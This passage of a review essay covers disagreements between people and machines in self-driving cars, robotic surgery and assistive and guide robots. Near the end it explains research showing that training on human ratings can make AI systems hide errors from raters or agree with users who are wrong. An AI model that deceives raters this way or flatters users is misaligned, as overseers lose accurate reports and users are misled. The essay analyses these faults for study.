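China is moving towards level 3 more cautiously. Two models received conditional permits in 2025, according to the Xinhua report *自动驾驶系统安全要求国家标准发布* (唐 and 周, 2026). That December, the carmaker Changan was testing a level 3 car on roads in Chongqing with a technician supervising it. Experts cited by China Daily describe the country's first step as a controlled experiment to collect data from real roads and refine the technology and its standards. Such trials could show how quickly ordinary drivers respond to real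 takeover requests, if the operators publish the response times, including those of drivers who responded too late.

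## Surgery: image guidance and robots that disagree with the surgeon

A surgeon who removes a gallbladder has to cut the cystic duct, a short tube that joins the gallbladder to the main bile duct, and leave the main duct intact. Fat and a thin membrane cover both ducts, so surgeons have to infer where they run (Endo, Tokuyasu and colleagues, 2023, *Impact of AI system on recognition for anatomical landmarks*). Bile duct injuries occur in about 0.4% of these operations in Japan.

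*Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Cosma, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 252 bile duct injuries, which found that the primary cause in 97% of cases was a visual illusion rather than poor technique. Typically, the surgeon mistakes the main bile duct for the cystic duct and cuts it. A machine that perceives the anatomy differently might prevent some of these injuries, but it can also be wrong.

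### What each party perceives

In keyhole surgery, the surgeon sees the tissue through a camera, knows what anatomy to expect and remembers the operation so far. Touch is limited because many surgical robots pass little or no force back to the surgeon's hands. The da Vinci 5 robot can return some of that force, and its maker, Intuitive, announced European clearance for this feature in September 2026 (Nordqvist, 2026, *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*).

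The machine may have a scan from before the operation, the tracked positions of the instruments, and a neural network trained to label tissue in the camera picture. *FDA clears Smith+Nephew's AI-powered arthroscopy platform* (Eydis, 2026) describes a system for joint surgery that builds a 3D model from the patient's scan and overlays it on the live video. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the system in 2026.

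### Registration and how it goes wrong

Registration is the alignment of a scan with the patient's body. In a common method, the surgeon touches several points on the patient with a tracked pointer, such as the corners of the eyes, and the software matches them to the same points on the scan. It then looks for the rotation *R* and the shift *t* that minimise

Σ ‖*R p*_i + *t* − *q*_i‖²

where *p*_i is a point on the scan and *q*_i is the matching point on the patient. The software can then show the position of any tracked instrument on the scan.

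A close match at these points does not guarantee a close match at the target. If the points are all on the face and the rotation is off by one degree, the error 10 centimetres deeper is about 1.7 millimetres.

The formula also assumes that the body is rigid. This works well for the skull but badly for the liver, which can move by a centimetre or more as the patient breathes. In abdominal keyhole surgery, the team pumps in gas to make room for the instruments, and this changes the shape and position of the organs. Pulling and cutting can move the tissue even further from where the scan shows it.

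A surgeon can test the alignment by touching a recognisable landmark and comparing its position with the one shown on the screen. The landmark should be close to the target, because the error at the nose is a poor guide to the error at the base of the skull.

### A barrier in the wrong place

A virtual fixture is a software barrier that resists or blocks an instrument near a protected region. The simplest kind behaves like a spring:

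*F* = *k* × *d*

Here *d* is how far the instrument has passed the barrier, *k* is the stiffness and *F* is the force that pushes back on the surgeon's hand. The surgeon can push through the barrier if the stiffness is low, but a very high stiffness effectively makes it a wall. A robot that the surgeon operates from a console can also block movement without any force on the hand, by not following the hand controls past the barrier.

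Consider an artery 4 millimetres wide, with a barrier planned 1 millimetre outside its wall on each side. A registration error shifts the barrier 2 millimetres to the right.

On the artery's right side, the barrier is now 3 millimetres from the wall, so it covers 2 millimetres of tissue that the plan treated as safe. An instrument 1.5 millimetres from the artery is 1.5 millimetres past the barrier. The barrier has a stiffness of 2 newtons per millimetre, so the surgeon feels 3 newtons, about the weight of 300 grams. On the left side, the barrier is 1 millimetre inside the artery, so an instrument can pierce the wall without meeting any resistance.

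| Design | Right side: safe tissue behind the barrier | Left side: part of the artery unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Hard block | The surgeon can't reach the tissue without switching the barrier off | Nothing stops the instrument at the wall |
| Resistance | The surgeon feels a push of 3 newtons and can continue | The surgeon feels nothing at the wall |
| Visual warning | A coloured outline covers safe tissue, and the surgeon can ignore it | The outline leaves the artery's left edge bare |

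When the registration is right, a hard block is the most effective way to stop a slip of the hand. When the registration is wrong, the block overrides the surgeon, who may be able to see that the tissue is safe. Resistance leaves the decision to the surgeon but doesn't explain the disagreement. An outline of the artery can reveal the error, because a surgeon who sees the artery next to its outline knows that the scan is out of place. This doesn't work when fat hides the artery, which is also when the surgeon most needs the scan.

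An outline with light resistance therefore seems a better default than a hard block, at least in soft tissue. The resistance slows a careless movement, and the outline lets the surgeon check whether the barrier is in the right place.

Designers could also widen the barrier. If registration errors in one direction follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 millimetres, a 1-millimetre margin leaves a given side of the artery exposed about 31% of the time. A 4-millimetre margin reduces this to about 2%, but puts much more safe tissue out of reach. The surgeon may have only a few millimetres of room near the gallbladder.

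### Reports about a sinus navigation system

Sinus surgeons work close to the eyes, the brain and the carotid arteries, and often use navigation systems to track their instruments. In 2021, Acclarent announced that it had added AI to one such system, the TruDi Navigation System. A Reuters investigation, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), carried by Tuoi Tre News, examined reports that the FDA had received about TruDi.

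In the roughly three years TruDi was on sale before the change, the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. It has since received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. The reports describe injuries to at least ten people between late 2021 and November 2025. Most allege that the system gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both are suing.

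The number of reports per year rose about ninefold, but this does not prove that the AI caused any injury. The count doesn't show how many operations used TruDi in each period, so wider use could explain part of the rise. The FDA warns that reports often lack detail, that several can describe the same incident, and that reports alone can't establish blame.

Acclarent denies the allegations in both lawsuits and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent and TruDi in 2024, says the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. It says there is "no credible evidence" of a causal link between the injuries and either the system or its AI. Reuters could not verify the patients' claims.

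Even if the navigation was wrong, the AI may not have been at fault. TruDi's machine learning identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates a path between two points that the surgeon chooses. An error in registration, tracking or the recorded shape of the tool can also make an instrument appear in the wrong place. An FDA recall notice describes a software version that showed the tip of a curette, a scraping instrument, in the wrong position. The notice lists a leak of the fluid around the brain and damage to the base of the skull among the possible consequences.

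One patient's lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's own records showed he had no idea he was near the carotid artery. If so, the surgeon and the system may both have had the instrument in the same wrong place, with no mismatch to detect. The best protection is to check the instrument's position against a landmark before each risky step, even when nothing seems wrong.

### AI that marks safe and dangerous zones

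Software can avoid registration by labelling the live camera picture directly. This suits gallbladder surgery, where the tissue moves too much for a scan to stay aligned. One system marks a "Go" zone, where cutting should be safe, and a "No-Go" zone around the main ducts and vessels. Three surgeons marked the zones on frames from 290 operations and a fourth checked their work, according to the review *Artificial intelligence applied to laparoscopic cholecystectomy*.

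Cosma and colleagues report how well the software's zones matched those drawn by surgeons. In the F1 scores below, a perfect match is 1, and the score drops when the software misses part of a zone or marks too much.

| | Development data | Data from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Go zone | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| No-Go zone | 0.83 | 0.80 |

On the outside data, the software classified 92% of the picture correctly but found only 52% of the safe area. Most of that 92% may be background. Missing some safe tissue mainly slows the surgeon down, but marking a duct as safe could cause an injury, so a designer should require stronger evidence for a Go label than for a No-Go label.

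Researchers later applied the system to videos of 11 operations with a bile duct injury and 11 without. In the injury videos, surgeons worked outside the Go zone more often. But some of the movements that caused the injuries were inside the zone, so staying in it would not have prevented every injury.

#### How often surgeons changed their minds

Endo and colleagues tested whether an AI's marks changed where surgeons thought the ducts ran. Four beginners and four experts watched 20-second clips from 20 operations and drew the ducts. They then watched each clip again with the AI's marks and could correct their drawings.

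They changed 43 of the 160 drawings, or 27%. A committee of four surgeons judged 30 of these changes safer, 12 irrelevant to the first cut, and one, by a beginner, more dangerous. The committee rated 77% of the experts' changes as safer, compared with 62% of the beginners'.

These figures don't show that the surgeons became more accurate. The researchers counted a change as safer if it moved the main duct's line towards the gallbladder, which encourages a more cautious cut whether or not the new line is right. The AI's marks overlapped only loosely with an expert's, scoring 0.53 out of 1 for the main duct and 0.21 for the cystic duct. Nobody watched the clips twice without the AI's marks, so seeing the clips again may explain some of the changes.

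Sonoda, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety*, compared answers with and without AI. Ten trainee surgeons judged where a first cut would be safe, each using ordinary video for five operations and AI-marked video for the other five. They were right 58% of the time without the marks and 90% with them. (The paper's discussion puts the first figure at 64%.)

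This is a large improvement, but the AI's marks and the correct answers were both based on expert readings of the anatomy, so the trainees could score well by following the overlay. The overall scores don't show whether they could spot its mistakes. The study also left out patients with moderate or severe inflammation, whose anatomy is harder to recognise.

#### Evidence from live operations

Researchers have displayed AI landmarks during small numbers of real operations, but Cosma and colleagues found no study that showed fewer bile duct injuries. Such evidence would be hard to collect because the injuries are rare. A trial would need about 23,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the injury rate from 0.4% to 0.2%.

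False alarms could also be a problem. One system in the review used a fluorescent dye to help identify the main bile duct. It detected the duct in more than 99% of the clips that showed it, but also reported it in 25 of the 31 clips that did not. It was still 94% accurate overall, because almost all the clips showed the duct.

### A robot that accepts spoken correction

With zone-marking software, the surgeon still makes every movement, but the robot in *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) clips and cuts by itself. In a test on tissue outside a living body, it completed these steps of gallbladder removal on all eight gallbladders without human intervention.

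According to the developers' project page, also titled *SRT-H* (2025), the robot uses two neural networks. One watches the operation and chooses an instruction in ordinary language for the next task or to correct an error, such as "move the left gripper closer to me". The other turns that instruction into movement. The developers trained the system with about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 pig gallbladders. In some demonstrations, they deliberately put the robot in a bad situation, such as a missed grasp, and showed how to recover.

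In one video of the tests, the robot's clip applier was about to close on both tubes when the language network corrected it to clip only one. People can also correct the robot. Periop Leader (2025) reports that it responded to spoken commands such as "move the left arm a bit to the left". According to Donlon, the robot was slower than a human surgeon, but the results were comparable.

Eight successes out of eight is encouraging, but the sample is small. A robot that failed 31% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. The tissue also didn't bleed or move with breathing, although the robot coped with a blood-like red dye that it had not encountered in training. Axel Krieger, one of the developers, told The Robot Report that the work was a proof of concept.

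Spoken correction lets the robot defer easily, which is right when it has misjudged a grasp. But if the surgeon has mistaken the main bile duct for the cystic duct, a robot that deferred would clip the wrong duct. Commands such as "move left" also change the robot's actions without changing how it identifies the tissue. To settle a disagreement about what the tissue is, the surgeon would need to say something like "that is the main duct", and the robot would need to compare this with its own view and reply before cutting.

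Learned systems have since operated on live animals. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) describes one that removed the appendix in three of four rabbits. In the fourth, a separate safety controller stopped an arm at the handover because of a problem with its joint positions. The AI had not yet moved any tissue, so this was a good time to stop.

### Why stopping can be dangerous

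Stopping partway through an operation can harm the patient. An instrument that presses on a bleeding vessel has to keep pressing, while one that burns through tissue should switch off its current at once. A grasper that freezes while holding the gallbladder may tear it as the patient breathes. A single stop command for the whole robot would be wrong for at least one of these instruments, so each needs its own fallback action.

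A robot's stop can also last longer than anyone intended. *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026) reports that a robot stalled for 3.7 minutes during a gallbladder operation on a live pig, until someone restarted its software. A surgical team therefore has to be ready to continue by hand.

The rule that lets either party stop an action suits the moments before an irreversible step, such as clipping and cutting in gallbladder surgery. Before that step, the surgeon should reach the "critical view of safety" by clearing the tissue around the ducts, freeing the lower third of the gallbladder and confirming that only two structures enter it. Sonoda and colleagues cite a study in which surgeons recorded this view in their notes for 72% of operations, but a review of the videos found it in only 35%.

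An AI could flag its disagreement at that point without interrupting a cut. Cosma and colleagues describe a live test in which an AI agreed with surgeons in 39 of 40 operations on whether they had reached the view. But if surgeons often wrongly believe they have reached it, agreement with them is a poor measure of whether the AI could correct them.

If the disagreement remains, the surgeon may be able to choose a plan that doesn't depend on whether the surgeon or the robot is right. When the gallbladder is severely inflamed, for example, surgeons sometimes remove only part of it and avoid the area where they can't identify the ducts.

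### Who has authority and what regulators ask for

Nordqvist reports that surgeons still control operations in hospitals, and Sonoda and colleagues state that the surgeon keeps final responsibility when using their AI. This is a good reason to let the surgeon push through or switch off a barrier, but a weaker reason for the machine to stay silent, because an anaesthetised patient can't notice the surgeon's mistake or object to it.

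A virtual fixture overrides the surgeon if the software drew the protected region. If the surgeon drew it before the operation, the barrier enforces the surgeon's own earlier decision, and pushing through it means changing that decision. The display should therefore show whether the surgeon or the software drew each region.

In September 2026, the FDA published draft guidance on what makers of surgical robots should submit before selling them. Kelly (2026), in *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*, reports that it covers delays between the surgeon's movement and the robot's, control of the instruments' position, the surgeon's view, software, clinical data, labelling and training. Tests of position control and delay can reveal inaccurate movement, but they can't establish whether the robot has identified the tissue correctly.

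The draft applies to robots under a qualified practitioner's direct control or supervision. According to Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems*, the draft excludes autonomous robots and those operated from outside the operating room, although some of its advice may be relevant to them. FDA's *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026) announces a workshop on both kinds for 2 and 3 December 2026. The agency has also put AI and surgical robots among its guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, according to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026).

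Reuters reports that the FDA doesn't require makers to test most AI devices on patients, and that makers can instead cite earlier products that had no AI. SAGES, a society of gastrointestinal and endoscopic surgeons, argues that regulators designed the current device classes for tools with fixed functions. A comparison with an older product can't show how surgeons will respond when the AI marks the wrong duct. To find out, a maker would have to include deliberate errors in simulated operations and measure how often surgeons notice them.

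## Assistive and guide robots: who has the last word

The user of an assistive arm has a stronger claim to the last word than a surgeon or a driver has. A user who wrongly overrules the arm is usually the one who gets hurt, whereas a surgeon who wrongly overrules a robot injures a patient. The user is also usually at home, doing things that most people do without anyone's permission.

Users also know facts that no camera shows. The cup on the counter may belong to a visitor, or a jar labelled "sugar" may hold salt. But some users can't perceive hazards that the robot detects. A blind person may not notice a quiet electric car, and some people with spinal cord injuries can't feel heat in their hands, so a robotic arm's temperature sensor may be their only warning.

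### Asking a wheelchair arm for a reason

In Besch and colleagues' system, the user steers a wheelchair-mounted arm with a joystick. When the gripper gets close to an object, the arm offers to complete certain actions, such as a grasp. If it doesn't offer the action the user expects, the user can ask why in ordinary speech and then dispute the answer.

A language model then searches three records: a database of the kinds of object the robot knows, a world model of the objects it has currently located, and an action model that lists the conditions for each action. The user and the robot can differ about objects or actions, either in general or in the current scene, which makes four types of divergence. Besch and colleagues add a false divergence, in which the user thinks something is wrong but the robot could act.

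| Type of divergence | The user thinks that | The robot's records |
|---|---|---|
| Object, in general | The robot knows what a pineapple is | The database contains no pineapple |
| Object, in this scene | The robot has located the purple mug | The world model contains no purple mug |
| Action, in general | The robot can cut apples | The robot has no training in cutting |
| Action, in this scene | The robot can pour from the thermos | The gripper isn't holding the thermos |
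| False | The robot can't grasp the apple | The grasp is available |

The search has four steps:

1. Look for the object in the database. If nothing matches, tell the user that the robot doesn't know this object.
2. Look for the action among those available now. If it is there, tell the user that the robot can do it.
3. Look for the object in the world model. If it is missing, tell the user that the robot hasn't located it.
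4. Look for the action among those with unmet conditions. If it is there, name the missing condition. If not, tell the user that the robot hasn't learned the action.

Unlike the original method of model reconciliation, this system doesn't need to know the user's beliefs in advance, because the user's question reveals the relevant one.

Suppose the user asks why the arm can't grasp the greenish cup. The language model matches these words to a green mug in the database. The grasp isn't available and the world model contains no green mug, so the arm replies that it hasn't located one. If the user objects that the mug is right there, a vision-language model searches the camera picture and, if it finds the mug, suggests how to move the wheelchair for a better view. If that fails, or if the model can't find the mug either, the system accepts the user's claim and adds the mug to the world model.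 It then asks the user to steer the gripper to the mug so that the robot has a position for it. In a shorter run on the real robot, without the picture search, the arm offered the grasp after the correction and completed it.

Users can correct only what the robot has recorded about the current scene. Teaching it a new kind of object or action often takes an expert.

#### How well it worked

The researchers tested the system on 40 episodes, each with a picture, a matching world model and a user's question. They ran every episode three times.

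| Task | Episodes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Explain that an object is missing from the world model | 13 | 100% |
| Explain which condition is unmet | 11 | 78.8% |
| Suggest how to recover | 16 | 78.1% |

A vision-language model given the pictures and questions, but not the robot's records, did considerably worse on all three tasks. A photograph of a closed drawer can't show that the robot has recorded the drawer as open.

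Many of the wrong explanations came from odd names in the robot's records. The kitchen cabinet appeared under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes took for a bag. A glossary of such names raised the accuracy for unmet conditions to 92.4%. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers wrote the glossary after looking at the failures and tested it on the same kind of episode. In an early trial, the model also concluded that a greenish mug was present because the robot had located a green apple.

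The language model that produced the answers also marked them, but its marks agreed closely with those of one author. Besch and colleagues ran no user study, so nobody yet knows whether people with motor impairments would find the explanations clear or would object at the right moments.

### A user who is wrong about a hot pan

In one of the paper's examples, the robot has recorded a microwave as closed and the user objects that it is open. The system overwrites the record, and the actions that depend on an open microwave become available. This is the right result if the robot was wrong, but the procedure doesn't check the user's objection against a sensor.

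Suppose the arm may hand over a pan only once it has cooled, and its sensor has measured the pan at 90 degrees. The user asks why the arm isn't bringing the pan, is told the pan is hot, and replies, "But the pan is cold!" If the system handles this as it handled the microwave, it records the pan as cold and offers to bring it.

Overwriting the record sets the chance that the pan is hot to zero, which discards the sensor's evidence. Suppose the sensor alone makes it 95% likely that the pan is hot, and users are right about such things nine times in ten. After the user objects, the odds that the pan is hot are 19 × (0.1 / 0.9), or about 2.1 to 1, which is a 68% chance. Even if users were right 99% of the time, the chance would be 16%.

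People tend to discover a wrong claim about whether a mug is there quickly, because the robot's gripper closes on air, but they may not notice a wrong claim about a pan's temperature until the pan touches someone's skin.

A safer system would keep both the sensor reading and the user's statement, with the source and time of each. The robot should normally accept what the user says about whose cup it is or what a jar holds, since it rarely has better evidence. If a correction affects a safeguard against burns, the arm should measure again, preferably with a second sensor, before it changes the record. If the measurement still conflicts with what the user said, the arm could put the pan on a heatproof mat on the table, which gives the user most of what they asked for without bringing hot metal near their lap. Corrections should also expire, because a pan that was cold when the user said so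 can heat up after someone lights the hob.

### When the user can't see the hazard

A blind person who walks with a guide dog has accepted in advance that the dog will sometimes refuse a command. The Israel Guide Dog Center's *What Is Intelligent Disobedience?* (2025) says that when this happens, handlers must learn to pause and feel the dog's body language rather than insist. The centre describes this as one of the hardest parts of the training.

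The dog doesn't make every decision, though. Hwang, Giudice and colleagues (2025), in *GuideNav*, interviewed 26 guide dog handlers and nine trainers, and observed more than 15 hours of walking. Dogs help with tasks such as finding the pavement, but the handler judges whether a street is safe to cross. A command to go forward at the kerb therefore reflects the handler's judgement, based largely on sound, and the dog's refusal acts as a second check.

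Robots could copy this arrangement, but they have to detect the right hazards. Handlers told Hwang and colleagues about accidents with glass doors, which lidar often fails to detect. A robot that relied on lidar could lead its user into the glass without refusing.

A low robot can also pass safely under something that hits the person behind it. *Not an Obstacle for Dog, but a Hazard for Human* (2026) describes a test course with a bent branch and a lamp that endangered only the person. The system therefore has to plan for the user's body as well as its own, and account for the user's height, because a branch that hits a tall person may miss a short one. The six test users were sighted people in blindfolds, all at least 173 centimetres tall, so the test provides little evidence about shorter users or people with years of practice walking without sight.

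#### Stops, refusals and trust

There is little direct evidence on how blind people react when a robot refuses a command. Hornig and Mirsky suggest that researchers could use their Intelligent Disobedience Game to study this. In Kuzmenko and Shvai's written scenarios, people trusted refusals most when the robot offered an alternative, such as fetching a dolly for an overloaded crate. But these people had read about the danger in the scenario. A blind user at a kerb has only the robot's report of it, and may trust the refusal much less.

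A guide robot's stops are the closest thing to refusals that researchers have studied over time. In *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (Hata, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2026), six people, five blind and one with low vision, walked through a museum with a suitcase-shaped robot once a week for three weeks. When something blocked the robot, it stopped and gave a one-sentence reason based on its camera image. The user could wait, deal with the obstacle, or press a button to make the robot ask people to move or help.

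Users acted on fewer than half of the 308 messages. They learned that small movements back and forth meant the robot was looking for a way around, and some waited to act until it seemed truly stuck. They also let the robot do more of the talking. One man made all his own requests in the first week, had the robot make 57% of them in the crowded second week, and went back to making most of them himself in the third. He said he had always wanted to do the same things as sighted people, but his voice didn't carry in the noise.

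The robot's reasons were sometimes wrong. It often confused queues with crowds, which matters because a user should wait in a queue but may ask a crowd to move. The researchers had instructed the language model never to use phrases such as "I do not know" or "I cannot judge". This kept the messages short, but it also kept the robot from expressing uncertainty, which would have prompted a user to ask someone nearby.

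In the third week, the robot repeatedly failed to detect a slanted wall until it was too close to get away. It correctly announced a wall each time, but didn't tell the user that it was trapped and needed someone to move it. Several participants said they would feel uncomfortable asking strangers to do that, partly because the robot was heavy.

### How much explanation people want while walking

Explanations generally help, but people differ in how much they want. In *From Woofs to Words* (2026), legally blind people walked to a conference room with a robot dog. The experiment compared minimal speech, a description of the surroundings, and that description combined with an explanation of the route. Participants rated the combination highest for usefulness and ease of communication. Binghamton University reports that the robot also offered a choice of routes with travel times before it set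 off. Only seven people took part, according to Robophilosophy's *Robot Dog Helps Blind Navigation*, and legally blind people can have some remaining sight.

Spoken explanations also improved the walks in *Understanding Expectations for a Robotic Guide Dog for Visually Impaired People* (2025). Some participants preferred a noisier gait because they could hear where the robot was. In *WanderGuide* (2025), users fell into three groups by how much description they wanted, and they adjusted the level themselves.

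Sighted designers can easily overlook the problems that a robot's constant speech causes. Hwang and colleagues warn that sounds and vibrations from navigation aids often distract blind people, who rely on environmental sounds to know where they are and what is around them. A robot that describes the surroundings while a car approaches could drown out the sound of the car.

In *Beyond Omakase*, Kamikubo, Kayukawa and colleagues (2025) studied when people ask a guide robot for information. Thirteen blind participants walked through a busy museum with a robot and could follow it passively, question it or take charge. When people standing still blocked the way, 89% of the switches away from passive following were to asking questions. Participants then took charge after 89% of the answers, because the path usually stayed blocked until someone spoke up. When passers-by had only crossed the robot's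 path, participants went back to following after 79% of the answers.

People also asked what was in front or whether the robot could try a detour, often when the crowd was stationary, whereas with a moving crowd they more often asked about the robot's actions, such as why it was turning right. A researcher answered in place of the robot, and real software would probably have answered more slowly and less reliably.

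These results favour short messages by default, with more detail on request. But when the robot refuses, it should always give the reason straight away. "Stopped, car from the left" takes about two seconds to say and lets the user tell a refusal from a breakdown or a blocked path. The user can then listen for the car.

### How much autonomy users want

People accept a lot of automation if it follows their lead. *Control Without Control* (2026) examined robots that respond to a user's natural behaviour, including a feeding robot that decides when to deliver the next bite. Users could feel in control without giving explicit commands, as long as they had a rough idea of how the robot responded to them. They felt less in control when a bite came too early or when they felt they had to sit unnaturally still. Some users wanted to give a deliberate signal instead.

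A robot that offers a bite of food before the person is ready overrules them in a small way. Nobody is better placed than that person to know when they are ready. When a disagreement concerns the user's own body or wishes, the robot should nearly always defer to the user.

Explicit control can work even for people with little movement. *People with motor impairments help develop robotic feeding assistant* (Sadiq, 2025) describes Jonathan Ko, a lawyer with a spinal cord injury who used a feeding arm at home for a week, steering it with a mouth-operated joystick.

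Who controls the automation seems to matter more than how much automation there is. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked 21 young adults to imagine using four household robots and rate their sense of control on a five-point scale. The table gives the differences in ratings implied by the paper's statistical model.

| Robot | Sense of control, compared with a robot the user steers |
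|---|---|
| Learns from the user's demonstrations and then acts alone | 0.9 points lower |
| Follows the manufacturer's program | 1.9 points lower |
| A remote professional steers it | 2.0 points lower |

Participants also wanted more control when the stakes were higher, such as when the robot prepared a snack for a child with allergies. This makes design harder, because serious risks are also the strongest reason to let a robot intervene. The participants were mostly students or graduates who had watched a video, so people who depend on a robot every day may answer differently.

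In *The Impacts of Unreliable Autonomy in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Lin, Unni Krishnan and Li, 2023), 13 young adults used a real robot arm to sort coloured objects from a distance. When the automation made no mistakes, they preferred the version that automated most of the task, although they were less engaged when using it. Performance suffered when the researchers added errors, but more frequent errors didn't consistently drive people back to manual control. They were more willing to use automation whose mistakes took little effort to correct. This supports including an ability to object, as in the system by Besch and colleagues, provided that objecting doesn't disable a safety check.

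Another approach lets users choose the amount of help. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025), users could turn a dial at any point in a task to change how much the arm's software influenced its movement. A dial suits people whose strength or patience varies during the day. But it only blends the user's commands with the software's, so it can't settle a disagreement about whether a pan is hot. If the same dial also controlled safety stops, someone who turned it down because the arm was clumsy would lose their protection against burns.

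The same applies to a smart wheelchair that brakes for obstacles. To eat at a table, the user has to drive closer to it than a normal collision limit allows. The user needs to be able to cancel the braking for that table without switching off stair detection.

People's reactions to being overruled also depend on whether they expect it. Volunteers who tested the guide robot in *BUDD-e* (2025) liked that it didn't make unexpected decisions, as guide dogs sometimes do. Some of a dog's unexpected decisions come from distraction, but others may save its handler's life. A robot that never surprised anyone would be pleasant to walk with, but it would also fail to refuse when it should.

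### Protection and the right to take risks

Sorell and Draper (2014), in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, put the user's autonomy ahead of the other aims of a home robot, including safety. Their framework is for frail older people who can still make their own decisions. A person without a disability can carry a hot pan carelessly without asking anyone, so a robot that forbids its user to do the same holds that user to a stricter standard.

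Ghosh, Liedo and Riek, in *The Problem of Ableist Paternalism in Assistive Robotics*, define paternalism as acting for someone's benefit without their consent or against their will. They note that critics in disability studies have documented a long history of such treatment of disabled people. *Human Autonomy as a Design Principle for Socially Assistive Robots* (2022) warns that making a robot more independent can make the person less so, especially an older person who has already lost some independence. Overruling people may also harm their health. Yang and colleagues cite evidence linking a greater sense of control to better physical health and well-being in older adults.

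One argument for protection is that someone who thinks a pan is cold hasn't chosen to risk a burn. The arm would also be putting the pan in their lap, so its designers can't treat the injury as unrelated to what the arm did. Other people may be at risk too, such as a grandchild beside the wheelchair.

An opponent can object that people have always justified paternalism by saying "you would agree if you knew what we know." The objection is serious, and the best answer is for the robot to tell the user what it perceives and see whether they agree. If there is time for a warning, the robot has little reason to assume what the user would want. There is no such time when a blind pedestrian is about to step in front of a car, so a refusal is much easier to defend there than in a kitchen.

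Suppose the user hears the warning and still wants the pan. If they accept that it is hot, they have chosen to take the risk, and the arm should normally bring it unless someone else is in danger. If they think the sensor is broken, they haven't accepted the risk, because they don't believe there is one. The arm could ask, "If the sensor is right, the pan is at 90 degrees. Should I bring it anyway?" Some people would say yes and others would ask for another reading.

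A robot that warns of an approaching car is reporting a fact about the scene, but some apparent hazard warnings are really opinions about what the user can manage. Mirsky imagines a guide robot that can safely take the next turn but predicts that the route will lead to a crossing its handler can't safely manage, so it proposes another route. Proposing another route is helpful, but refusing the original one would be harder to justify, because the handler may have used that crossing for years and knows their own abilities better than the robot does.

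The argument for user autonomy weakens when the user can't understand or remember the risk, as in advanced dementia. But a robot can't reliably judge this from a few odd commands, since the user may simply know something the robot doesn't. People who know the user should make that assessment and review it.

The ACCOMPANY project discussed such conflicts with 123 older people and carers in France, the Netherlands and the UK. One scenario involved a man who didn't want anyone alerted to his falls. Participants favoured persuasion, negotiation and compromise, and thought agreements between users and providers, made before a robot enters the home, could help.

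Such an agreement could let users decide in advance which interventions they want. They might choose a firm stop for anything above 60 degrees near their lap, a spoken warning for hot drinks, and no comment on what they eat. The finding by Yang and colleagues suggests that people would resent these limits less if they had chosen them. Users would still need a way to change their choices later, and no list will cover every hazard. An agreement would also give users little choice if the provider supplied the arm only to people who accepted its standard terms.

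## Training a system to handle mismatches

Developers often train AI systems on human approval. People rate what the system does, and training makes highly rated behaviour more frequent. This works badly for perceptual mismatches, because the rater may have misread the scene.

Suppose a rater and a robot disagree in many scenes about whether an object is present, and the rater is right in 60% of them. The rater approves only when the robot acts on the rater's view.

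| How the robot settles mismatches | Approved | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Always accepts the rater's view | 100% | 60% |
| Always acts on the true state | 60% | 100% |
| Always keeps its own first view | 0% | 40% |

Training on approval alone would push a robot towards agreeing with raters even when they are wrong. It loses approval each time it corrects a rater's mistake, although those corrections are the main benefit of having a second observer. The problem would not show up in the ratings either, because a robot that always agrees with the rater would get a perfect score even if it were wrong in 40% of mismatches.

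Raters would make fewer of these mistakes if they first saw more evidence, such as a thermometer reading or a replay of the car's lidar data.

### Raters who see only part of the scene

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method. People compare two examples of a system's behaviour and choose the better one. Software infers from many such choices what people value, and the system learns to produce as much of that as possible. The standard method assumes that people saw everything that happened.

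Lang and colleagues instead model a person who sees part of what happened and forms a belief about the rest. The probability that this person prefers one example to another is

P(*o* preferred to *o*′) = σ(β[*V*(*o*) − *V*(*o*′)])

Here *o* and *o*′ are what the person saw of each example, and *V*(*o*) is how good they expect the whole example to be from what they saw. The constant β measures how consistently they choose the example they expect to be better, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The system therefore learns how good its behaviour looks, which may differ from how good it is.

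The paper assumes that the same events always look the same to the person. It proves that if the behaviour that looks best is not the best, a system trained this way will have at least one of two faults. One is deceptive inflation, in which the system leads people to overestimate its results. The other is overjustification, in which it sacrifices real value so that people don't underestimate its results.

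In the paper's examples, an assistant installing software either hides error messages or fills its log with unwanted detail. A robot arm that puts away glasses could develop similar habits. If it chips a rim, it might put the glass down with the chip facing away from the rater's camera. If the rater is suspicious, the arm might waste time turning every glass slowly in front of the camera. It could develop either habit without intending to mislead, because training strengthens whatever behavior earned better ratings.

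Developers can reduce the problem by accounting for what the rater could see. In four small simulated cases, the method that made this adjustment found the best behaviour in three, while the standard method never found it. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck, because the rater's choices did not contain enough information to identify the best behaviour.

The adjustment requires a good estimate of the rater's beliefs, which is hard to get. The analysis also assumes that the system observes the true state. In a perceptual mismatch, the system may be wrong, so correcting for the rater's limited view solves only part of the problem.

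### Evidence that models give in to users

Visual sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user even when an image shows that the user is wrong. The studies below test conversation about images, not physical action. They suggest a risk for robots that use similar models, but they can't show how often a robot would act on a user's mistake.

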